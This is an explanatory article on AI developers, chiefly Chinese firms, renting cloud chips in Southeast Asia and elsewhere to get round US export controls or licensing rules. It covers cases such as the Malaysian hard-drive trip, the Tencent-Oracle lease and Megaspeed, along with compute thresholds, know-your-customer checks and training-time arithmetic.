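# Training AI models on rented foreign cloud computing to avoid regulation

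## How renting chips abroad works and which rules it can avoid

A company that trains an artificial intelligence model needs thousands of specialised chips, but it does not have to own them or keep them in its own country. It can rent them from a data centre abroad, send its training data there, run the training over a network connection and copy the finished model home. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS Holdings, told Asia Times that Chinese companies unable to bring chips into the country can still send their data abroad for training.

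Chinese firms have reportedly rented computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to use American-designed chips that US export law keeps them from buying. If a country required its AI developers to hold a licence, a developer there might also try to avoid the requirement by training abroad. The government might respond by making cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power) check who their customers are. The reports about Chinese firms don't establish whether training abroad would let a developer avoid a licence requirement, or whether customer checks would prevent it.

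Renting chips is not by itself a sign of evasion. According to estimates in *AI Chip Users* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic run mainly on chips rented from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The terms of a foreign lease can look the same whether the tenant wants cheap electricity or wants to avoid a regulator.

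### Training, weights and the units of computing

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training exposes the model to data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them. Training abroad is useful because the intensive computation happens once, in one place, and produces a file. Anyone with a copy of that file can run the model on other chips in another country.

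The rented chips are AI accelerators, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud providers could help regulators, says that the clusters used to train leading models contain thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators. It also says that, with the technology of the time, a large training run needed all its chips in one place. A developer going abroad therefore had to find one large site rather than combine spare chips from a dozen small ones.

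Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. One A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law, would take about 53,000 A100s for one week or 5,300 for ten weeks. Real runs need considerably more chips or time because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

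Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity above 15 million H100-equivalents. A rented cluster of 10,000 H100s is big enough for serious training but makes up less than a tenth of one percent of that total.

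### Renting, leasing and co-location

A developer can use foreign chips under three kinds of contract, which differ in who owns the chips, who can switch them off and who can see how heavily they are used.

The most familiar arrangement is renting chips by the hour or by the year. The cloud provider owns and operates the chips, and the customer uses them over the network without taking possession of them, which lawyers call remote access. The provider bills by chip-hours, so it knows roughly how much computing each customer has bought, and it can cut a customer off in the middle of a run. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, contrast this with selling chips abroad, after which the exporting country cannot recall them or control what the buyer does with them.

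A developer can also lease a whole cluster, a set of chips wired together to work on one job. The provider still owns the hardware, and the developer still uses it remotely. But the developer is now the only tenant, and the provider may have bought the chips with that tenant in mind. In that case it is hard to argue that the chips were shipped for anyone else, a point American regulators have used in a legal argument.

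In co-location, the customer brings its own servers and rents only space, electricity, cooling and a network connection. The landlord does not bill for chip-hours and may know little beyond how much power the servers draw. This is not remote access, because the customer possesses the chips.

Accounts of offshore training often fail to distinguish buying computing power from installing one's own servers. The industry experts whom Asia Times consulted treated both as easy ways to get the same Nvidia chips. On ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis distinguished Chinese firms' renting from cloud companies from their use of data centres built abroad. He named ByteDance, which created TikTok, as a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. The two routes may be commercially interchangeable, but export law treats them very differently.

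### Rules on inputs and rules on conduct

A government can try to control AI training through rules on inputs, which restrict something the developer needs, in practice the chips. It can also use rules on conduct, which restrict what the developer does, for instance by requiring a licence before anyone trains or releases a powerful model.

American export controls regulate inputs to AI training. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, requires a licence to export advanced chips to China. Since November 2023, the requirement has also covered exports to Chinese companies in other countries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence whenever the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country on the American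 arms-embargo list, wherever the recipient is located.

The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China but does not ban them all. Under BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials have since January 2026 considered applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to conditions. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits, Asia Times reported. Beijing has also asked large technology companies to consider Chinese chips first, so a Chinese firm that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia may be responding to pressure from both governments.

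Of the three arrangements, co-location does the least to avoid the American rule. A Chinese company that buys controlled servers for a hall in Malaysia needs the same licence as it would for Shanghai, so it can lawfully install its own cabinets there only with a licence or with chips outside the controls. Hourly renting did the most to avoid the rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites BIS's earlier advice that supplying computing capacity is not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to a lawyers' commentary in the National Law Review (2026), Chinese companies in the middle of the decade could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them elsewhere.

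The rules were less clear about leases of a whole cluster. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered chips exported to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commentators in the National Law Review expected this interpretation to surprise many companies in the region. Another American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, also covers smaller rentals above a set amount of computing.

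A rule on conduct applies to the developer or the model, regardless of where the chips came from. Suppose a country requires a licence for large training runs, and a developer based there trains in Malaysia without one. The developer may be legally allowed to buy or rent the chips, in which case exporters and customs officers have no grounds to refuse it. Whether it has broken its own country's law depends on whether that law applies to training within the country, to companies established there, or to models offered to people there.

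The reported Southeast Asian cases all concern the American rule on inputs, and they are good evidence on whether the logistics can work. A licensed developer, meaning one whose own country requires permission or sets conditions for training or releasing a leading model, faces a rule on conduct. Getting the chips would solve that developer's practical problem but leave open whether the rule still applied.

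### Thresholds and customer checks

Rules on conduct usually apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), so that small projects are exempt. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for models above 10^26 FLOP. Neither is a licensing requirement, but a licensing law could use the same kind of threshold.

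Heim and Koessler favour thresholds based on training compute because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts and an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it. They would use thresholds only as a first filter, since compute is a rough guide to risk. Some small models pose serious risks, some large ones pose few, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also defends thresholds as an easy but imperfect way to identify models of concern in advance, and examines how developers might avoid them.

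Which stages of training to count is also disputed. The preamble to the EU Act counts the computing used in every stage that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after the main run. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it. That figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put far more computing into the later stages. If a developer does the main run in one country and the rest in another, a law that counts only work done at home could therefore miss most of the total.

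Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. They require a business to establish who a customer is, who owns or controls it and, in some versions, what it wants the service for. American banks must identify each customer, verify the people who ultimately own it, look harder at risky cases, keep monitoring the account and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim proposed the same for cloud providers, starting above a FLOP threshold. A large customer would provide proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and owners, a broad statement of purpose and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom it sublets the computing. The provider would convert chip-hours into FLOP and start the checks before the customer crossed the threshold.

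When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on H200-class chips in January 2026, it required recipients in China to use rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users.

What a provider has to find out about a customer depends on which rule it is checking for. For the American export rule, the decisive fact is where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. For a licensing law, the provider must also learn whether the customer is training a model, whether the run will pass the threshold and whether the customer holds a licence. *Governing Through the Cloud* says providers could cut off customers who lack a developer's licence. But Egan and Heim concede that providers struggle to verify what customers say about their plans, because training and large-scale inference both use many chips and some services are built so that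 the provider cannot see what the customer is running.

Banking also shows how reporting rules can fail. American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. A developer could try something similar by dividing its work among accounts or providers. Banks themselves largely ignored the reporting rules from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

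### The kinds of evidence

Press reports and official records can establish that a particular company rented particular chips. But these sources are incomplete because contracts are private, and the number of reported cases doesn't establish how widespread the practice is. Calculations about chips, data and networks can show what a developer could do, but they can't show that any developer did it. Legal texts set out what a rule covers, but not how officials will enforce it.

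Estimates of total computing power have wide margins of error and often measure something related to what researchers want to know, but not the same. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them, leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals and does not break ownership down by location. If a Chinese firm rented chips abroad, they would be listed under the cloud provider's name. Forecasts of a new rule's effects have the same gaps and also depend on assumptions about how companies will react.

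Past cases of businesses moving their computers to escape a rule give some idea of how AI developers would react to regulation, to the extent that the costs and penalties were similar. The most direct tests of customer checks are field experiments, in which researchers approach companies under invented identities and record what documents they ask for. The results apply to AI only to the extent that the service requested resembles a cluster of several thousand chips. The seller of such a cluster has more reason to look closely at the buyer, but also more money to lose by turning the buyer away.

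## Reported cases of Chinese firms training in Southeast Asia

Only one published case covers a whole training job, from packing the data to returning the finished model. The other named cases concern leases, loans and applications for export licences, and much of the reporting on them relies on anonymous sources. In each case it matters who supplied the information, whether the rules as then understood allowed the arrangement, and whether anyone trained a model on the chips or merely leased them.

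### The hard-drive case

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers, planning to build a model there and take it back to China. Raffaele Huang and Liza Lin reported the trip in the Wall Street Journal in June 2025, in an article that Mint republished. They cited people involved in the work and a document from a company register, but did not name the developer.

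Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected large changes to be difficult once the data had left the country. They flew the data to Malaysia on drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months. On a trip the year before, they had packed all the drives into one piece of luggage. This time they split them among four suitcases to avoid arousing suspicion at Malaysian customs. They went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

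This is good evidence that a developer can complete a training job abroad and keep the product, but weaker evidence of how large that job can be. Nvidia's training servers usually hold eight chips each, so 300 servers would hold about 2,400, which is at the bottom of the range that *Governing Through the Cloud* gave for the clusters used to train leading models. If the developer stored each parameter in two bytes, a common format, 300 gigabytes could hold 150 billion parameters, although the files also contained other results. The job was probably more than a small adjustment to an existing model, but Huang and Lin did not establish whether the engineers trained one from scratch.

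The developer had first used the same data centre in July 2024, through a Singaporean subsidiary. Then Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the end users of their chips more strictly, and late in 2024 the data centre's operator asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. Both thought a Malaysian customer might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

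The change of company is the most important part of this case for anyone designing customer checks. The data centre knew who its customer was and proposed the change to hide the customer's identity. A know-your-customer duty on cloud providers would rely on the same kind of business that helped this customer get round the chip sellers' checks. An auditor who checked only the Malaysian register would have found three local directors and a holding company, and little to suggest a developer in China.

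It is unclear whether anyone broke American law. BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told the Journal that her colleagues were "consistently concerned" about Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. In its last days, the Biden administration proposed limits on how many chips each country could buy, and conditions on buyers that could have barred Chinese users. In May 2025, two months after the engineers' trip, the Trump administration said it would scrap the limits but warned American companies to take steps to stop customers from using their chips to train Chinese models. BIS's current reading of its 2023 rule depends on majority use of a data centre, and may or may not cover the arrangement, because nobody has published the developer's share of the site.

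Huang and Lin also found two smaller cases in the same market. A technology firm in Beijing took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company, according to people familiar with the deal. This is evidence that the firm leased the servers, but not of how it used them. Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, said on the record that he had put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers to lease out. The fund's manager found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data hall in Malaysia. A provider that finds its customers before buying chips can hardly claim not to have known whom the chips were for.

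Malaysia's trade ministry responded to the Journal's article on 18 June 2025. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the ministry was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken domestic law. It added that Malaysian law did not class servers with Nvidia's AI chips as controlled goods and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions". It also said that circumventing export controls was illegal and promised to help other governments monitor trade in sensitive goods. These promises concerned goods, but in a rental the chips stay where they are and only a few suitcases of hard drives cross the border, so the ministry had no obvious rule to apply. The Chinese foreign ministry said that it required Chinese firms to obey local law and opposed pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China.

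### Alibaba, ByteDance and the DeepSeek exception

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the largest technology companies in China, were training their latest large language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance makes Doubao. The article, which appeared in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made only for China. Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance responded to the newspaper's questions.

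These two sources provide the best public evidence that Chinese companies have trained leading models abroad, because they referred to training and to the companies' newest models, while most other reports mention only leases. They did not say how many chips either company used or how much of each model's training took place outside China.

Some of the training must have stayed in China. Industry insiders told the newspaper that the companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they have to adapt models to Chinese clients' own records there. The companies were also turning to Chinese chips for inference. A model could therefore go through its expensive main training run in Malaysia, be adjusted later in Hangzhou and run day to day on Huawei hardware.

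Chinese firms usually leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. The newspaper described such leases as compliant with American export controls, because the Trump administration had scrapped the Biden-era rule that would have stopped them. A data-centre operator in Singapore called the practice "all legally compliant". The operator had a commercial interest in saying so, but most legal commentary at the time agreed. In hindsight, BIS's later statement about majority use makes that position less secure, particularly for a data centre whose only large tenant was Chinese.

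DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was the exception. People with knowledge of the matter said it trained its models in China, on a large cluster of Nvidia chips that it had assembled before the American bans took effect. It was also working with Huawei on the next generation of Chinese chips, and Huawei had stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou.

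A year later, this exception looks less certain. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Business Standard reported from Nikkei Asia. The US has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so a Chinese company must have either rented the chips or used smuggled ones. DePue's claim concerns newer models than the Financial Times report did, so both may be right. But his evidence identifies only the type of chip, so it can't show whether the companies rented Blackwells in a country such as Malaysia or used smuggled ones in China.

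### What ByteDance leases in Johor and Batam

Leases are easier to document than training because data centre landlords publish accounts and apply for electricity. ByteDance appears to hold the most leases. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, The Straits Times cites several industry and government sources who say the company leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. This Malaysian state, across the strait from Singapore, has roughly 60% of the country's data centres.

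Much of the computing seems to be in buildings that belong to DayOne, the international business of China's GDS Holdings. According to ChinaTalk, DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that it describes only as a global technology company with "a leading short-form video platform", which is probably ByteDance. A source familiar with DayOne told The Straits Times that TikTok had leased less than 40% of the 2.3 gigawatts that customers had booked. The two figures may be compatible, since bookings can include halls that DayOne has yet to build, which don't yet bring in revenue.

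The same source said that TikTok uses DayOne's buildings for ordinary processors, not AI. If so, much of the Johor capacity that analysts attribute to ByteDance stores and delivers videos. The claim comes from one unnamed person with an interest in keeping DayOne clear of the American rules, and it covers TikTok, not necessarily the rest of ByteDance. Still, it is a reason not to assume that data centre capacity is used for training. The Financial Times also noted that Alibaba and ByteDance use Southeast Asian data centres to serve customers outside China.

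In July 2025 Verdict's *Oracle to establish cloud services centre in Indonesia*, citing a Bloomberg report, described Oracle's plan to lease all of DayOne's plots at a technology park on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, with room for at least 120 megawatts. ByteDance was DayOne's largest customer and Oracle its second largest. Oracle is also one of ByteDance's main suppliers in Asia, so ByteDance may use DayOne's buildings both as a direct tenant and through Oracle. ChinaTalk counts the Batam site among those whose users are probably Chinese.

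DayOne's defenders point out that four of its five largest customers are non-Asian companies, including Oracle. Even if true, this doesn't show who runs programs on Oracle's chips. A simple customer check would require DayOne to identify Oracle as its tenant, but not to find out who uses Oracle's chips.

ByteDance did not break the rules by leasing this capacity, as most people read them before November 2026. None of these sources describes a specific training run there. The evidence that ByteDance trains models in Johor consists of the accounts of the Financial Times's two witnesses and the presence of suitable buildings.

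### Tencent in Osaka and with Oracle

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has also rented computing capacity abroad. In December 2025 it was using Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, in a data centre near Osaka, Japan. This account comes third-hand from Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026), which relied on the financial site Benzinga's summary of a Financial Times report. It supports the claim that Tencent leased capacity but doesn't cover what Tencent did with the chips.

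At the end of September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to a second, far bigger lease of about 100,000 advanced chips for five years, spread over several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia. The contract was worth about $7 billion, and Tencent was to pay about 30% in advance. On 4 November, the newspaper reported that Oracle had cancelled the contract after American officials raised concerns. Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) carried the story from Reuters, which could not verify it. Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not comment.

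Neither company has identified the chips. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, calculated that $7 billion for 100,000 chips over five years is about $1.60 per chip per hour. SemiAnalysis had estimated $2.35 for an H100 on a one-year contract, so Tencent would have paid about a third less. Long contracts usually come with a discount, and older chips would also explain a low price, so the price is weak evidence of which chips Tencent was to receive.

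The contract broke no rule in force when the companies signed it, according to the Financial Times. Oracle gave it up because American officials objected. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa gives more details from the original report in *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма под натиск*. Two people described the American approach to Oracle, and one of them said senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had urged Tencent to support Chinese chipmakers, so the deal faced pressure from both governments.

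The case is weak evidence of training, since Oracle cancelled the lease about five weeks after it became public and no one has reported that Tencent used any of the chips. It is better evidence of what a government can do without a rule. American officials could influence Oracle because it is an American company that depends on American-designed chips and the US government's goodwill. A country with an AI licensing law but no large cloud company or chip designer of its own would have had to persuade another country's companies.

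The day before the cancellation, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese companies. BIS also uses a threshold of half, but it measures Chinese customers' share of a single data centre rather than of a provider's whole business.

Three people told Reuters in early November that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington restricted access, and that others had already contacted data-centre operators. Two of them said smaller AI laboratories were considering the same. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, as the report was titled in The Business Times, describes plans and enquiries but does not establish that any company signed a contract. The companies' hurry to act before new restrictions suggests they believed renting was still lawful.

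### The applications to own chips abroad

ByteDance and Alibaba did not plan to keep renting computing power. In November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the export-control statute to publish the government's records of AI chip licences for Chinese buyers. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that the US Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000.

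ChinaTalk also found applications in the disclosure from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, for data centres of their own in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all of these applications without action, neither approving nor refusing them. The request was about eleven times the size of the Oracle lease, and ChinaTalk estimates that the chips would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

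The figure of 1.12 million depends on ChinaTalk's reading of the records. The committee's announcement does not mention it, and *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, Eastland and Ford's Bloomberg article on the same records, does not either. Eastland and Ford report that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested, but they do not separate sites in China from sites elsewhere. Tencent received approval for all 150,000 chips it requested.

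The applications appear lawful, since the 2023 rule requires a licence for chips going to a Chinese company's own building in Malaysia. BIS never granted the licences, so no training can have resulted from the applications. They do show how much computing the two companies wanted outside China, and that the companies sought official permission for this part of it.

Some licensed chips may still have ended up abroad. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission for up to about 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The House records end in May, before James's August report, so they can't be used to confirm where those chips were to go. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to Chinese customers, including those that BIS had approved.

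The records also show the results of customer checks by the US government itself. BIS approved sales to Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies. New York Times reporters visited the two companies' offices in China and found them empty, and nobody present had heard of either firm, according to Dhar, in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*. Mast called them "fake companies". An empty office doesn't prove that, and the Commerce Department says that several agencies deliberate over each licence. But every application from Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as low. If specialists with months to study an application approve a buyer that reporters cannot find at its own address, a cloud provider's sales staff are unlikely to do better on paperwork alone.

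### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, draws more on official records than any other. Megaspeed started in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg, which called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk puts its purchases at $7.5 billion or more. Megaspeed described itself as an official Nvidia cloud partner.

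American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it had diverted chips to China. In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation and disclosed that Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Singapore has its own investigation, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reported that both were continuing in late November.

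On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to provide them with any item subject to American export rules. BIS will normally refuse such licences. The order came from a committee of five departments. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes its reason as a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing products. The order does not specify which products or name any recipient, and it is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

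Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. On 12 November it announced that it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and make an inventory of its processors. The inventory could help test the main accusation, that chips went to China, by showing whether they are still in their racks.

One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. In 2024 it lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and secured the loan against Speedmatrix's whole business. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. Reuters reported these facts in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), citing company filings and a Financial Times report. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" on the grounds that Apex "has never diverted" restricted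 chips, and said it would use every legal avenue to protect its rights.

The New York Times separately alleged that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL Power. If that is right, three different companies held three of the roles that customer checks try to distinguish. YTL supplied the building under a co-location contract, Speedmatrix ran the chips, and Alibaba used them remotely while its subsidiary financed Speedmatrix. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said that it provided space, power, cooling and connectivity. That role is compatible with the newspaper's account, because a company providing those services need not know who is using the chips.

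The diversion and Johor accusations involve different conduct under different rules. Diverting chips means moving them into China without a licence, which is smuggling and has been illegal throughout. Using chips that stay in Johor is renting, which most lawyers would have thought permissible before November 2026, subject to BIS's disputed view about majority use. Alibaba's statement that Apex never diverted chips addresses only the diversion accusation. Neither the blacklisting nor the filings show that Alibaba trained a model on Speedmatrix's hardware. The filings show that an Alibaba subsidiary lent Speedmatrix money, but not how much.

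MSFusion, another of the seven, shows how quickly a check on a customer's ownership can go out of date. Megaspeed listed it as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024. By 2026 its only shareholder was a Cayman Islands company, according to Malaysian filings that The Business Times examined for *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* reports that MSFusion now denies any shareholding link with Megaspeed. This denial doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 listing, since the ownership may have changed in between.

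The criminal investigation was still open in early December. On 2 December Nvidia's chief lawyer, Tim Teter, answered questions from four members of Congress in a closed session. According to the committee's summary, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, the official in charge of export controls had let Teter ask enforcement staff about Megaspeed, and they told him that sharing details of an open investigation would be "highly unusual".

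### Smuggling cases in the same region

Other prosecutions in the region concern only smuggling and are not evidence of how much renting goes on. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying about where Nvidia servers would end up. The servers went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and the Singaporean government did not know their final destination. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek. Singapore said it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls but would not condone businesses using their connection with Singapore to avoid them.

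In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors said that the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a substantial part went on to China. No court has convicted the defendants.

Chip smuggling and training abroad affect each other. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that smuggling had become harder, which was pushing Chinese companies to take their data abroad. Reuters reported that in November 2026 traders in China's grey market were stockpiling chips because they expected a crackdown, while other companies were trying to reserve capacity overseas. A developer that loses one route has an incentive to try the other. Customer checks at a data centre in Johor would not catch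 developers who use smuggled chips in China instead of renting.

### Malaysia's instructions to data centres

Malaysia has become stricter since its first response to the hard-drive case. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export, re-export, tranship or transit high-performance American AI chips. The rule addresses smuggling but does not cover a customer in Beijing who uses chips in Malaysia remotely. The ministry's inquiry into Speedmatrix is also limited to exports. On 13 November 2026 the ministry said it was working with customs officers to find out whether the company had re-exported any of its chips. It also said it had never given Megaspeed or Speedmatrix clearance to operate.

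The day after the blacklisting, the ministry said the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would give every data-centre operator in Malaysia the seven names and advise them not to host those companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This is only advice, and it covers a list drawn up by Washington. The ministry did not ask operators to find out who else might be behind a customer. It had to correct the list immediately because PT Megaspeed International, one of the three companies that BIS had placed in Malaysia, is Indonesian and, according to the investment authority's records, neither runs nor rents a data centre in Malaysia.

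Malaysia's government is cautious partly because it cannot easily offend the United States or China, which are both large investors. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of all investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by China and Singapore with about 38 billion each.

Johari Ghani, the trade minister, nevertheless told operators on 18 November that they "must comply with US rules and regulations" or leave. He said the same day that he was still trying to learn from Washington what the new licensing requirements covered, and whether they applied to services that a data centre provides to third parties. In June 2025 his ministry had told operators that their commercial decisions were their own.

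## What training at a distance requires and what traces it leaves

The engineers who carried 60 hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 thought that sending the data over the internet could take months. A calculation gives roughly the same answer, but also suggests that distance causes a developer few other problems. Working on someone else's machines and splitting one training run between several sites both cause more trouble.

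### Moving the data and the model

Transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. The engineers had 80 terabytes, or 6.4 × 10^14 bits. At full speed, a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 74 days to transfer this data, and one of 1 gigabit a second would take about 7 days. The engineers' estimate of "months" therefore implies a connection of around 100 megabits a second. A six-hour flight moves the same data at the equivalent of 30 gigabits a second, not counting the time to copy it on and off the drives.

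The data for a leading text model would fit in the same suitcases. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At four bytes per token, that is about 59 terabytes.

Downloading the trained model is much easier. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes. Downloading it takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, or under two days at 100 megabits per second.

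Very little data has to cross the border during training. The chips read the training data from storage in the same building, while the developer sends commands and receives progress reports. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, so 5,000 kilometres of cable adds about 25 milliseconds each way. The resulting round-trip delay of a twentieth of a second per command is negligible in a run that lasts months.

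ChinaTalk argued that network delay would probably prevent Chinese companies from using foreign chips for large-scale training. When a reader objected, the author replied that delay was "a real issue" but that Chinese law on exporting user data was another big barrier. The arithmetic supports the reader if the whole training run stays in one place, but delay would matter if chips in Johor had to work in step with chips in China.

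Chips in the same training run have to work in step. Several times a second, they analyse a batch of data, compute a small update to the model's weights and share it with all the other chips, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that networks inside a data centre can exceed 400 gigabits a second, while connections between sites usually offer less than 10. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 updates. Sending 2 terabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second line takes about 4.4 hours, so sending that much after every update would take about 119 years.

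### What a rented cluster can train

The length of a training run follows from a short formula:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips sustain in practice. Take 300 servers, as in the hard-drive case, and assume that each holds eight H100s with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the 2,400 chips perform about 9.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. They reach 10^25 FLOP in about 120 days and 10^26 in more than three years. The same assumptions give these times for larger clusters:

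| H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 122 days | 3.3 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 293 days |
| 24,000 | 12 days | 122 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

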